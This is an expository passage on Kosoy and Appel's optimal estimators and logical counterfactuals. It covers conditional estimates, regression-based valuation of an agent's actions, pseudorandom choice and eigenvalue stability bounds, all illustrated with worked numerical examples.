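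The difficulty is that a rival may use t² or t³ steps, so the estimator matches it only when its own budget is that large. At lower budgets the estimator can be noticeably worse. Kosoy and Appel therefore choose an error space that averages over budgets. It counts ε(n, t) as negligible if the sum of

ε(n, t) / (t log t)

over all budgets t ≥ 2 is at most M log log p(n), for some constant M and some polynomial p. These weights measure budgets on the scale of log log t, where going from t to t² is always a step of the same length. The estimator thus lags behind its rival by a roughly fixed distance on this scale. Because the best achievable error can only fall as the budget grows, and can't fall below 0, the total cost of the lag is limited.

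This standard is so lenient that, for a problem of size 1,000, it can allow large errors at every budget up to about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps. Kosoy (2015) had replaced an earlier error space with a smaller one, also based on log log t, for which similar existence theorems hold.

Some problems have optimal estimators without advice. A problem has one if an efficient algorithm can generate random questions together with their answers, even if the questions are hard to answer. The generated answers only need to be approximately right on average. The one-way function problem is an example, because an algorithm that chooses x and y first and then computes g(x) already has the answer.

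For such problems the estimator can learn from examples. It generates sample questions with answers, runs every short program on them, and then answers the real question with the program that had the lowest squared error. With a budget of 2²⁰, about a million, and answers between 0 and 1, Kosoy and Appel's construction tries about two million programs on 800 sample questions, running each program for up to a million steps on each question. The estimator is efficient in the theoretical sense but not useful in practice, because choosing a program only 20 bits long could take more than 10¹⁵ steps.

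Other problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose the answer is hard to compute but is the same for every input of a given size. One bit of advice per size would then be enough to answer every question correctly. An estimator that is optimal among those without advice must also match any estimator that uses one bit, because fixing the bit at either value gives an estimator without advice, which it already matches. It would therefore be right almost always. If no efficient algorithm without advice is that accurate, no optimal estimator without advice exists.

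### Comparison with logical inductors

A logical inductor's guarantees apply to an endless sequence of sentences, while an optimal estimator's guarantee is for the average input at each problem size. Both guarantees are about the long run, so an estimator can be arbitrarily bad at small sizes, just as an inductor can be on early days. But someone has to choose the estimator's distribution over questions. The choice isn't critical, because Kosoy and Appel show that with enough advice an estimator stays optimal if an efficient algorithm changes how much weight each input gets. The guarantee becomes weaker if the new distribution concentrates on rare inputs.

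Logical inductors also cover more kinds of question because they assign a probability to every sentence in a formal language. Kosoy and Appel doubt that such probabilities always mean something. A known amount of calculation settles a bet on whether 7614829 is prime, but a bet that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) might never be settled. Kosoy and Appel's estimators don't use sentences or proofs.

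Estimators are tested by their squared error, and logical inductors by whether a trader can make unlimited money. Orthogonality connects these tests. If a bettor buys S shares at the estimate P, and each share pays f, the average profit is E[(f − P) × S]. When an estimator has the orthogonality property, every efficient bettor's average profit or loss is negligible. Unlike a logical inductor's traders, this bettor may change its order abruptly when the price crosses a threshold. A logical inductor also has to price sentences that refer to its own prices, whereas in an ordinary estimation problem f doesn't depend on the estimate. Kosoy and Appel mention that they have constructed estimators for functions that do depend on the estimates. Their construction requires random advice and, like MarketMaker, uses a fixed-point theorem.

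The known logical induction algorithm needs no advice, but it is extremely slow. An optimal estimator is efficient once it has its advice, but that advice may be very hard to compute, or even uncomputable. If an efficient algorithm can generate the questions and answers without advice, an optimal estimator needs no advice either.

For counterfactuals, the most useful difference between logical inductors and optimal estimators is uniqueness. The logical induction criterion allows one inductor to value the ten-dollar bill at almost nothing and another to value it correctly. Optimal estimators for the same problem must agree on average, although for conditional predictions this at first seems to apply only when the condition is true.

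### Conditional estimates

There are two natural ways to estimate a payoff f given a condition L, such as "the agent takes the 10". One is to look for the best estimator on only the inputs where L is true. The other is to estimate "L is true, and the payoff is f" and divide by the estimated probability of L. Kosoy and Appel prove that both methods give an optimal conditional estimator, but dividing makes the errors larger.

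Let c be the probability of L, and v the correct conditional value. The joint estimate should be c × v. If it is too high by e, dividing by c gives

(c × v + e) / c = v + e/c.

This is how a tiny pricing error made the agent undervalue the ten-dollar bill. Kosoy and Appel's theorem therefore multiplies the allowed error by 1/c.

A conditional estimator seems free to return anything on inputs where L is false. The first method gives those inputs no weight, so errors there don't affect the score. Uniqueness on the inputs where L is true doesn't constrain the estimates elsewhere.

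### Agreement where the condition is false

Conditional estimates are constrained even where the condition L is false, if no efficient algorithm can identify those inputs. Suppose two optimal estimators conditional on L, P and Q, agree wherever L is true but disagree on 20% of all inputs. L must then be false on that 20%, and an efficient algorithm can detect these inputs by running both estimators and comparing the results. An optimal estimator R for the probability of L would therefore return a value close to 0 on most of them. So if R never returns less than 5%, P and Q can't disagree in this way.

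Kosoy and Appel turn this into a theorem about the average squared difference between P and Q over all inputs. In a simplified version of their argument, let 1_L be 1 where L is true and 0 where it is false, and let e be a small bound on each error.

1. P and Q nearly agree where L is true, so E[1_L × (P − Q)²] ≤ e.
2. (P − Q)² is an efficient test. Since R has the orthogonality property, replacing 1_L with R changes this average by at most e, so E[R × (P − Q)²] ≤ 2e.
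3. If R is at least r on every input, then E[(P − Q)²] ≤ 2e/r.

If e is 0.000001 and r is 5%, the average squared difference is at most 0.00004. P and Q can then differ by 0.1 or more on at most 0.4% of all inputs, including those where L is false. If r is only 0.000001, the bound is 2, which is no constraint because the squared difference between two probabilities is never more than 1.

A 2015 version of this theorem, which used the name "optimal predictors", requires that any negligible error remain negligible when divided by the estimated probability of the condition. Under the strictest standard for "negligible", the estimated probability may shrink as fast as 1/k³, for example, but not as fast as 2⁻ᵏ. If the error is 2⁻ᵏ, dividing it by 1/k³ gives about 0.000025 at k = 30 and rapidly smaller values as k grows, while dividing it by 2⁻ᵏ gives 1 for every k.

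To apply the theorem to the five-and-ten problem, suppose each input describes one such problem. The agent takes the $10 in some of them, and an optimal estimator gives the agent at least a 5% chance of doing so in every one. The simple rule "the payoff is $10" is always right when the agent takes the $10, so every optimal conditional estimator must return about $10 in those cases. By the theorem, it must also return about $10 on nearly all the problems where the agent takes the $5. An estimator that returned $0 only on those problems would reveal which action the agent takes. Kosoy and Appel draw the same conclusion for any efficient rule that is correct whenever the condition holds.

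But optimal estimators can agree on a conditional prediction that is a bad guide to action. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a cosmic ray makes a person turn right. If the ray struck unpredictably in 5% of cases, all optimal estimators would agree that turning right leads to disaster, even in cases where the person is healthy.

The theorem also needs the condition to be unpredictable on individual inputs, which a high overall probability doesn't guarantee. Suppose the agent takes the 10 exactly when the first bit of the input is 1. It takes the 10 half the time, but an estimator can predict the action with certainty by reading the first bit. When the bit is 0, a conditional estimator can return any payoff for the 10 without losing accuracy. Advice can cause the same problem for an agent whose rule is harder to compute. If there are only 50 inputs of each size, all equally likely, then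 50 bits of advice can list the agent's action on each. The estimated probability of taking the 10 is then close to 0 on every input where the agent takes the 5, and the theorem no longer determines what the 10 would have paid.

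## How can the value of each action be estimated when the agent's program uses randomness?

In Wei Dai's informal description of updateless decision theory, an agent compares its expected utility given each output its algorithm could produce. Optimal conditional estimators can supply these expected values, but they may need random advice, and if the advice differs between runs, the agent's action may differ too. The agent's code then determines only a probability for each action, such as 80% for *a* and 20% for *b*. In 2016 Kosoy proposed estimating the value of each action by *regression*, which here means fitting a formula to many cases so that it predicts utility from the action probabilities.

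### Where the randomness comes from

An agent that weighs its own actions has to predict itself, so its estimators make predictions about a computation that uses them. Suppose a program returns 1 if the estimated probability that it returns 1 is below 50%, and 0 otherwise. No fixed estimate comes close to being right, as with the program that looked up its own price. But if random advice produces an estimate of 49.9% half the time and 50% otherwise, the program returns 1 in half of its runs, and both estimates are very close to that average.

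*Reflection with optimal predictors* proves that, under a continuity condition, random advice is enough for any system of programs that use estimates of one another. A longer fixed string, such as a list of the probability of each short string, can replace the random one, but the estimator must then toss coins to choose a short string.

*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* describes an agent that draws random advice, estimates the payoff of each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that would most likely bring about good outcomes if you took it, according to Kocurek in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*. The agent therefore has a separate function for each action, which sets the action directly, runs models of the other players, and calculates the payoff. Randomness causes no difficulty for these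 functions because each one already specifies the action.

An agent that uses logical counterfactuals has only one function, which gives the utility of the whole situation and has no marked place to insert an action.

### Weighting by probability

Let pₐ be the probability that the program takes action *a*, and let u be the average utility over the program's coin tosses. Both numbers are mathematically determined, but a reasoner who hasn't computed them has to consider a range of cases, each with its own values of pₐ and u. For an optimal estimator, these cases are inputs that no efficient algorithm can tell apart.

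The obvious way to value an action is to average the utility over the cases, giving more weight to those in which the action is more likely:

E[u pₐ] / E[pₐ].

Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In case 1, the program takes *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2, and the utility is 9. In case 2, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and the utility is 7. The weighted average for *a* is

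(0.8 × 9 + 0.4 × 7) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 8.33,

and for *b* it is

(0.2 × 9 + 0.6 × 7) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 7.5.

These figures resemble those of *evidential decision theory*, which values an action by what taking it indicates. If the program takes *a*, the probability of case 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the figure for *a* is 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 7 ≈ 8.33. This figure estimates how good the situation is, given that the program happened to take *a*. It doesn't separate what *a* contributes from what *b* contributes in the same case.

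The formula gives an answer even when there is only one case. If the reasoner knows that case 1 holds, the formula assigns both actions a value of 9, as if the choice made no difference. But the reasoner can't tell from a single case how much of the 9 comes from each action.

### Fitting a value to each action

Kosoy's method looks for a list v of action values that explains how the utility changes from case to case. The predicted utility in each case is

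p · v = pₐvₐ + p_b v_b + ...,

the sum of the action values weighted by their probabilities in that case. The method chooses the v that minimises the average squared error, E[(u − p · v)²].

At the minimum, a small change to any one of the values can't reduce the error. For the value of *a*, this means that E[(u − p · v) pₐ] = 0, so the remaining errors have no pattern that tracks the probability of *a*. Writing this condition for every action gives

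E[p pᵗ] v = E[u p].

The matrix p pᵗ has a row and a column for each action. Its entry in row *a* and column *b* is pₐ × p_b, and E averages each entry over the cases.

In the two-case example, the top left entry is (0.8² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.4. Both entries off the diagonal are (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6)/2 = 0.2, and the bottom right entry is (0.2² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.2. The right-hand side is (5, 3), because (9 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.4)/2 = 5 and (9 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.6)/2 = 3. The two equations are

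0.4vₐ + 0.2v_b = 5
0.2vₐ + 0.2v_b = 3.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2vₐ = 2, so vₐ = 10 and v_b = 5. These values fit both cases exactly, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The regression puts *a* ahead by 5, compared with only 0.83 for the weighted averages.

If the program is deterministic, the regression gives the ordinary conditional expectation. Each p then has a 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other action, so pₐ × p_b is 0 for any two different actions, and pₐ² equals pₐ. The matrix therefore has the probability of each action on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The equation for *a* becomes P(a) × vₐ = E[u pₐ], and dividing by P(a) gives the average utility in the cases where the program takes *a*.

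With two actions and an exact fit, the weighted averages only understate the difference between the actions. With three actions, they can rank the worst action first. Suppose that *a* is worth 10, *b* is worth 0 and *c* is worth 5, and that three cases are equally likely:

| Case | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* | Probability of *c* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |
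| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The weighted averages are 7.8 for *a*, 8 for *b* and 5.8 for *c*. Action *b* has the highest average because the program takes it only in case 1, where it usually takes *a*. Taking *b* is evidence of a high-utility case but contributes nothing to the utility. The regression recovers the values 10 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 5 for *c*.

### When the equation has no unique solution

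If the reasoner knows that case 1 of the two-case example holds, the only constraint on the values is 0.8vₐ + 0.2v_b = 9. The pairs (vₐ, v_b) = (10, 5), (9, 9) and (8, 13) all satisfy it. Adding 1 to vₐ and subtracting 4 from v_b never changes the prediction, so the regression doesn't determine which action is better.

In this situation the matrix is *degenerate*, which means that it has zero as an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies some nonzero list of numbers. Here the matrix multiplies the list (1, −4) by zero, giving (0, 0). Statisticians have the same problem, which they call collinearity, when their explanatory variables always move together. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006) describes linear regression as one of the most common models in which such a problem occurs.

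The regression is also unreliable when the matrix is close to degenerate. Suppose that in case 2 the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.21 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. With action values of 10 and 5, the utility in case 2 is 8.95. If the reasoner overestimates this as 9.05, the fitted values become 8 for *a* and 13 for *b*, so an error of 0.1 reverses the ranking. With the original probabilities, the same error would have changed the values only to 9.95 and 5.2.

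The smallest eigenvalue measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest value of E[(p · w)²] over all lists w whose squared entries sum to 1, so it measures the least effect that a mistake of a given size in the action values can have on the predicted utilities. It is about 0.076 in the original example and about 0.00004 when the two cases are nearly alike.

The regression needs uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, because coin tosses alone don't keep the smallest eigenvalue above zero. If everyone knows that an agent tosses a fair coin between two actions, p is (0.5, 0.5) in every case, and every entry of the matrix is 0.25. This matrix is degenerate, as is the matrix for an agent that everyone knows will take *a*.

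### Optimal estimators for action values

To apply the regression to logical uncertainty, Kosoy replaced the averages with optimal estimators. Each input x has its own action probabilities p(x) and utility u(x), both of which may be hard to compute. An estimator V is an efficient algorithm that takes x and returns a value for every action. Its score depends on how well p(x) · V(x) predicts u(x), even though V may be unable to compute p(x).

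V is a *relative optimal estimator* if, for every efficient rival W, there is a negligible ε such that

E[(p · V − u)²] ≤ E[(p · W − u)²] + ε × (1 + E[(p · (V − W))²]).

The factor after ε allows more slack when V and W make very different predictions. A probability estimate stays between 0 and 1, but the definition does not limit how large the action values can be. Despite this slack, Kosoy proved three theorems about these estimators.

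**Uniqueness.** If V₁ and V₂ are both relative optimal estimators for the same problem, then E[(p · (V₁ − V₂))²] is negligible, except perhaps for a negligible set of problem sizes. This extends the uniqueness of ordinary optimal estimators, but only the predicted utilities have to agree. In the example with a single case, one estimator could return 10 and 5 while another returns 8 and 13, because both predict a utility of 9.

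**The matrix formula.** Let M be an optimal estimator for the entries of p pᵗ, and let b be an optimal estimator for the entries of u p. Then

V(x) = M(x)⁻¹ b(x)

is a relative optimal estimator, where M(x)⁻¹ is the inverse matrix, which solves the equation for the action values. M(x) must have an inverse for every x, and the factor by which this inverse can stretch a list must be at most some bound γ. If M is symmetric, this means that none of its eigenvalues is closer to zero than 1/γ. If M is optimal up to an error ε and b up to γ²ε, then V is optimal up to about γ²ε. When there is a single condition that is either true or false, M has just one entry, the estimated probability of the condition, and the formula becomes the ratio that Kosoy and Appel use for conditional estimates.

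**Stability.** Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of M(x) is at least 1/γ for every x, and that V₁(x) and V₂(x) never have a length greater than γ. If V₁ and V₂ are both optimal up to an error of γ⁴ε, then, apart from a constant factor,

E[‖V₁ − V₂‖²] ≤ γ⁵ε,

where ‖V₁ − V₂‖ is the length of the difference between the two lists of action values. So the values themselves now have to agree, including the values of actions that the agent is very unlikely to take.

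*Logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* covers the case of a single condition. The proof here follows the one for that case but replaces the condition's estimated probability with M. The last step divides by the smallest eigenvalue, which turns γ⁴ into γ⁵.

The fifth power makes the requirement hard to meet. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.05, then γ is 20 and γ⁵ is 3.2 million. With an error ε of 10⁻¹⁰, the average squared difference is at most about 0.0003, so the estimators typically differ by less than 0.02. But if the smallest eigenvalue is 0.005, the bound with the same ε is 32, which is of little use. The requirement is easier to meet in the long run, because under the strictest standard for "negligible", γ can grow as fast as any fixed power of the problem size.

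Kosoy also showed that the matrix formula gives the right values in simple cases. Suppose the utility is exactly p(x) · v(x), where an efficient algorithm can compute the payoffs v(x). If the eigenvalue bound holds and the errors are small enough, the formula returns almost exactly v(x) on nearly all inputs. In the five-and-ten problem, it would value the actions at about $5 and $10, even where the agent is unlikely to take the $10.

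All this requires the smallest eigenvalue of M to stay away from zero, which is impossible if an efficient algorithm can compute p(x). In that case, M(x) would have to be close to p(x)p(x)ᵗ on most inputs, and that matrix is always degenerate when there are at least two actions. The agent's probabilities must therefore be hard to predict, and pseudorandom choice can make them so.

### What the straight line assumes

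The regression assumes that utility changes in proportion to the action probabilities. This is exactly right if the program draws one action, the rest of the world responds only to that action, and each action has the same payoff in every case. The fitted value vₐ is then the utility of a program that is certain to take *a*. If none of the cases includes such a program, vₐ is an extrapolation.

The extrapolation can fail badly when the program runs in more than one place. Suppose that two copies of the program each toss their own coins and receive $10 if they choose different actions. If each chooses *a* with probability q, the expected payment is $10 × 2q(1 − q), which is $1.80 when q is 0.1 and $5 when q is 0.5. A regression on these two cases alone gives a value of $9 for *a* and $1 for *b*. Its squared error is zero, even though a program that always chose *a* would receive nothing. Adding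 a third case, in which q is 0.9, makes both values $2.87, but one can't tell from these values that an even mixture would earn $5.

The estimates can also be wrong when the action probabilities are correlated with something else that affects the utility. Suppose it rains half the time, and the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it is dry. In the rain, the utility is 6 with an umbrella and 2 without. On dry days, it is 9 with an umbrella and 10 without. The average utility is 5.2 in the rain and 9.8 on dry days, so the regression values taking the umbrella at 3.7 and going without it at 11.3. But always taking the umbrella would give an average of 7.5, compared with 6 for never taking it. The weighted averages, 6.1 and 8.9, also rank the actions wrongly, but by a smaller margin.

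Economists would say that the umbrella's probability is not *exogenous*. *Endogeneity and Simultaneity* calls an explanatory variable exogenous if it is uncorrelated with the error term, which stands for everything else that affects the result. The regression can't test this condition, because it uses only the joint distribution of p and u. As with the guessed coin in *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, that distribution doesn't show what causes what.

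An estimator that can recognise rain avoids this mistake, because V(x) can give the umbrella one value for rainy inputs and another for dry ones. The agent's choice may still reflect something the estimator can't detect, such as a better forecast of how heavy the rain will be. And if the agent takes the umbrella with probability exactly 0.8 whenever it rains, the matrix for rainy inputs is degenerate. The estimator can value the umbrella correctly only if this probability varies among the rainy cases for reasons unrelated to the weather.

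## How does pseudorandom choice keep these estimates stable?

The regression needs action probabilities that are hard to predict. In May 2016, Kosoy proposed that the agent ensure this itself by choosing its action using a computed quantity that its own estimators can't predict. If the agent also gives every action some minimum probability, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix stays above a definite bound on nearly all inputs.

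### Why tossing a coin isn't enough

Suppose an agent rolls a physical die to decide between two actions, taking *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2. Action *a* is worth 10 and *b* is worth 5. Everyone knows these probabilities, so p is (0.8, 0.2) on every input, and the matrix p pᵗ is always

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| *b* | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The top row is four times the bottom row, so the matrix has *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. With two or more actions, a rank-one matrix has zero as an eigenvalue, so the regression can't determine which action is better.

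Now replace the die with a calculation. For each input x, the agent computes a number between 0 and 1 and takes *a* if the number is at most 0.8. The input determines the number, but the estimators can't predict it. On 80% of inputs p is now (1, 0) and the utility is 10, and on the rest p is (0, 1) and the utility is 5. An estimator that can't tell these inputs apart does best by estimating the average matrix:

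| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 0.2 |

The right-hand side of the equation is (0.8 × 10, 0.2 × 5) = (8, 1), and the only solution is vₐ = 10 and v_b = 5.

The agent takes each action equally often in the two versions and earns 9 on average in both. But p and u are averages over the program's coin tosses, so the result of the die is averaged out before the regression. The computed number is determined by the input, so it makes the utility vary with the action from one input to the next, and the regression can use this variation.

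### The selection rule

An agent with several actions needs a way to turn unpredictable numbers into a choice with the right probabilities. Let q be the list of probabilities with which the agent wants to take its actions, and let h be a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each action. Kosoy's agent goes through the actions in order and takes the first action a for which

q(a) / (q(a) + the sum of q over all later actions) ≥ h(a).

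The left-hand side, which we call the threshold for a, is the probability that the agent takes a, given that it has passed over all the earlier actions. If q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the thresholds are 0.5 for the first action, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the second and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for the third. The threshold for the last action is always 1, so the agent always takes some action.

Suppose h is (0.7, 0.4, 0.9). The agent passes over the first action because 0.5 is less than 0.7. It takes the second because 0.6 is at least 0.4, and it never uses the third number.

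If the numbers in h were independent and uniformly random, the rule would give exactly the intended probabilities. The agent would take the first action with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the third with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The input determines h, but q can vary between runs because the agent calculates it from estimators that may use random advice. Suppose h(1) is 0.7 and the first threshold is 0.69 in half the runs and 0.71 in the other half. The agent then takes the first action in half its runs. So p may contain fractions on some inputs, which makes the general proof harder than the example of the replaced die.

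### What counts as unpredictable

Kosoy's definition of pseudorandomness resembles the one for logical inductors, but it applies to lists of numbers rather than sentences. It uses an efficient test S, which takes an input x and returns 1 if it selects x and 0 if it doesn't, and a function f, which turns the list h(x) into a single number. S may use random bits and an advice string whose length grows only with the logarithm of the parameters.

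The function h is pseudorandom *within precision d* if, for every such S and f,

|E[S(x) × (f(h(x)) − m)]| ≤ δ + L × d.

Here m is the average f would have if the numbers in h were truly random, δ is negligible, and L is the steepest slope of f. Selecting inputs with an efficient procedure therefore barely changes the average of anything measured about h.

For example, let f be 1 when h(1) is below 0.5, 0 when it is above 0.6, and linear in between. Then L is 10, and the average of f for a uniformly random number is 0.55. Suppose a test could select half the inputs and f averaged 0.65 on them. The left-hand side would then be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If d is 0.001, the upper bound in the definition is only 0.01 plus a negligible amount, so this h would not satisfy the definition.

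The definition includes the term L × d because a computed number may be only approximately uniform at very fine scales. If the agent rounds every number in h to two decimal places, a function with sharp peaks at the multiples of 0.01 will have a higher average on those numbers than on uniformly distributed ones. Such a function has a very steep slope, so the definition allows a large error for it.

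### Functions that qualify

Kosoy's existence theorem is about a function drawn at random, with a separate random list h(x) for every input x. With probability 1 this function is pseudorandom, provided that the inputs are spread widely enough. Specifically, the chance that two independent draws give the same input, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the inputs, must shrink fast enough as the problem size grows.

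The proof first takes a single test and a single function f with values between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. With N equally likely inputs, the probability that the test finds a deviation of s or more is at most

2e^(−s²N/2).

For a million inputs and a deviation of 0.01, this is 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²². The chance that any of a billion such tests would find a deviation that large is still only about 4 × 10⁻¹³. With a thousand inputs, the formula gives more than 1, so it doesn't limit the probability.

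Kosoy next shows that the number of tests grows only polynomially with the computing budget, because the advice is so short. There are infinitely many functions f, but Kosoy needs to check only sine and cosine waves up to a certain frequency, because combinations of these waves approximate every f with an error of at most a constant times L × d. The chances of failure at all problem sizes add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 failures occur at only finitely many sizes.

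The error standard in this theorem requires δ to be small for every computing budget up to any fixed power of some function of the problem size. Kosoy notes that this standard can be made at least as strict as the 2015 standard, which is based on log log t and for which optimal estimators exist. The same standard can therefore apply to both the estimators and the source.

The theorem doesn't provide an h that an agent could use. A randomly drawn function has no rule for computing its values, so the agent would need a table of them. For 100-bit inputs, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. The agent instead needs a function that it can compute but its estimators can't, so it must have more computing time than they do or information that they lack.

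The earlier example with a one-way function g suggests how this could work. The answer looks like a coin toss to any efficient estimator, but an agent with exponentially more time could try all 2ᵏ strings until it found x, and then compute the answer. The agent would need several such bits for each number in h, and one-way functions would have to exist. Kosoy and Appel expect that explicitly constructing an optimal estimator will often be difficult, because it requires proving that no efficient algorithm does better. Proving that a particular h is pseudorandom would be difficult for the same reason.

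Pseudorandomness is relative to a class of predictors, and a predictor with enough time can compute h just as the agent does. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) had already sketched an agent for two-player games that uses this fact. In the first stage, the agent estimates the value of each way it could respond to its opponent and chooses one by a series of "logical coin flips". It cannot yet predict the opponent's coin flips. In the second stage, it predicts the opponent's move, now with enough computing power to know the result of the opponent's first stage.

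### How far the smallest eigenvalue stays from zero

The main theorem requires a *probability floor* ζ, so that q(a) ≥ ζ for every action a on every input. With n actions, ζ can't be more than 1/n. The theorem also requires h to be pseudorandom within precision d, with each of its numbers uniformly distributed. Let M be a symmetric estimator for the matrix p pᵗ that has the orthogonality property, so that its errors have no pattern an efficient test can detect. Kosoy proves that the smallest eigenvalue of M(x) falls short of

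ζⁿ / (n(n + 1))

by at most δ + d/ζ on average, where δ is negligible. Inputs on which the eigenvalue is above the bound count as having no shortfall, so a high eigenvalue on some inputs can't make up for a low one elsewhere.

For two actions and a floor of 0.1, the bound is 0.01/6, or about 0.0017. It becomes tiny when there are many actions. For ten actions and a floor of 0.05, it is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶.

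The proof has four main steps.

1. Let w be a list that M(x) multiplies by its smallest eigenvalue, scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1. An efficient algorithm can compute w to high accuracy. By orthogonality, the eigenvalue is therefore close to (p · w)² on average over any group of inputs that an efficient test can select.
2. At least one entry of w, say the one for action m, has a square of 1/n or more. On inputs where the agent is certain to take m, p · w is just that entry, so (p · w)² is at least 1/n.
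3. For some values of h the agent is certain to take m, whatever q is, because the floor limits how far the thresholds can move. These values fill a box whose volume is at least ζⁿ.
4. A function that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside has a jump at the edge, and pseudorandomness covers only functions of limited slope. Kosoy therefore replaces it with a pyramid, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 over the box. Its average is at least ζⁿ/(n + 1), and its slope is at most 1/ζ, which is where the error of d/ζ comes from.

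Multiplying the average of the pyramid by 1/n gives the bound.

As an example of step 3, suppose there are three actions and the floor is 0.1. The first action's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.8, so its threshold does too. The second action's threshold is at most 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889, which it reaches when q is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If h(1) is above 0.8 and h(2) is above 0.889, the agent passes over the first two actions and takes the third, whatever its estimators return. With uniform numbers, this happens on about 2.2% of inputs (0.2 × 0.111).

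The main theorem still allows the smallest eigenvalue to drop to zero on rare inputs, but the stability theorem for action values requires a lower bound on every input. Kosoy closes this gap with a corollary in which the agent raises any eigenvalue of the estimated matrix that is below the bound up to the bound. By the main theorem, this changes the matrix very little on average if d/ζ is negligible. The altered matrix is then still an optimal estimate, and its smallest eigenvalue meets the bound on every input.

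### Why the bound is so low

The bound is much larger when q is fixed and known. The estimators can then use the frequency of each action but cannot predict when the agent will take it, so the best estimate of p pᵗ has the entries of q on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is the smallest entry of q. For q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) this is 0.2, whereas Kosoy's bound for three actions and a floor of 0.2 is 0.008/12, or about 0.0007.

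The difference arises because the general theorem assumes nothing about q except the floor, so it covers even a q that depends on h in the worst possible way. With a floor of 0.1, q could be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) whenever h(1) is at most 0.8 and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) otherwise. The agent would then take the third action on only the 2.2% of inputs where no allowed q could prevent it. The smallest eigenvalue would be 0.022, even though q always gives the third action 10%. An agent that can't predict h when it calculates q couldn't arrange this, but the theorem doesn't assume that h is unpredictable.

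With two actions, the bound of ζ²/6 is lower than it needs to be, even in the worst case. The agent is certain to take the first action when h(1) is below ζ and the second when h(1) is above 1 − ζ. These inputs alone contribute ζ to each diagonal entry of the average matrix and nothing to the off-diagonal entries, and the remaining inputs cannot lower any eigenvalue. So the smallest eigenvalue is at least about ζ if h is precise enough. The bound in Kosoy's proof has an extra factor of ζ because the proof also requires a low value of h for the last action, although the threshold for that action is always 1.

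### What the floor costs

An agent with a probability floor sometimes takes actions that it considers inferior. A standard way to choose the probabilities is to make q(a) proportional to

exp(v(a)/T),

where v(a) is the estimated value of action a and T is a positive number called the *temperature*, a term from physics. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly, and as T approaches 0 it almost always takes the best action.

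Suppose two actions differ in value by 1. The worse action then has probability 1/(1 + e^(1/T)), which is also the floor. The expected loss of utility is the same number, because the values differ by 1.

| Temperature T | Floor ζ and expected loss | Kosoy's bound ζ²/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0024 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0000075 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Reducing T from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the expected loss by a factor of about 18, but it also cuts 1/γ, the bound on the smallest eigenvalue, by a factor of more than 300. The effect on the action values is greater still, because the stability theorem multiplies the estimators' error by γ⁵, which is about 10¹³ at T = 0.5 and 4 × 10²⁵ at T = 0.2. For two actions, the direct argument gives ζ as the bound, which reduces γ⁵ to about 42,000 and 7 × 10¹⁰ respectively. Even then, an agent that wants to lose less than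 1% of the difference between its actions needs extremely accurate estimators.

In the long run the agent can avoid most of this loss, because the floor can shrink as the problem size k grows. If ζ is 1/k and there are two actions, the bound is 1/(6k²) and γ⁵ grows like k¹⁰, which is slow enough under the strictest standard for "negligible". The expected loss then approaches 0 and the action values remain stable. But Kosoy and Appel's general existence theorem for estimators uses a far more lenient standard, under which the floor must shrink much more slowly.

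The temperature rule works better than a constant floor when one action is very bad. If the values differ by 5 and T is 0.5, the worse action has a probability of 0.000045, which lowers the agent's expected value by about 0.0002, while a constant floor of 10% would lower it by 0.5. But such low probabilities weaken the guarantee, because the floor in the theorem is the lowest probability of any action. An agent using the rule must therefore keep its estimated values within a fixed range. At T = 1, if its estimates mistakenly differed by 20 for two actions, the action with the lower estimate would have a probability of at most about two in a billion, and the agent would almost never take the action that could correct the mistake.

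Kosoy originally introduced the temperature to decide which outcomes of a game are stable. Kosoy also describes the rule as giving the probabilities that maximise expected utility plus T times the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. For actions worth 1 and 0 at T = 0.5, the rule's probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119 give a total of 1.06, compared with 1 for always taking the better action and 0.85 for an even split.

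In these games, the players are programs that can read each other's code. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. But some other programs do just as well against a program that always defects and better against other opponents, so a small chance of meeting those opponents should favour them. An equilibrium usually counts as stable if it survives some pattern of small mistakes by the players. According to Kosoy, that test is too weak here, because one can choose the mistakes so that a bad equilibrium survives. A temperature removes this freedom by making worse mistakes much rarer than mild ones.

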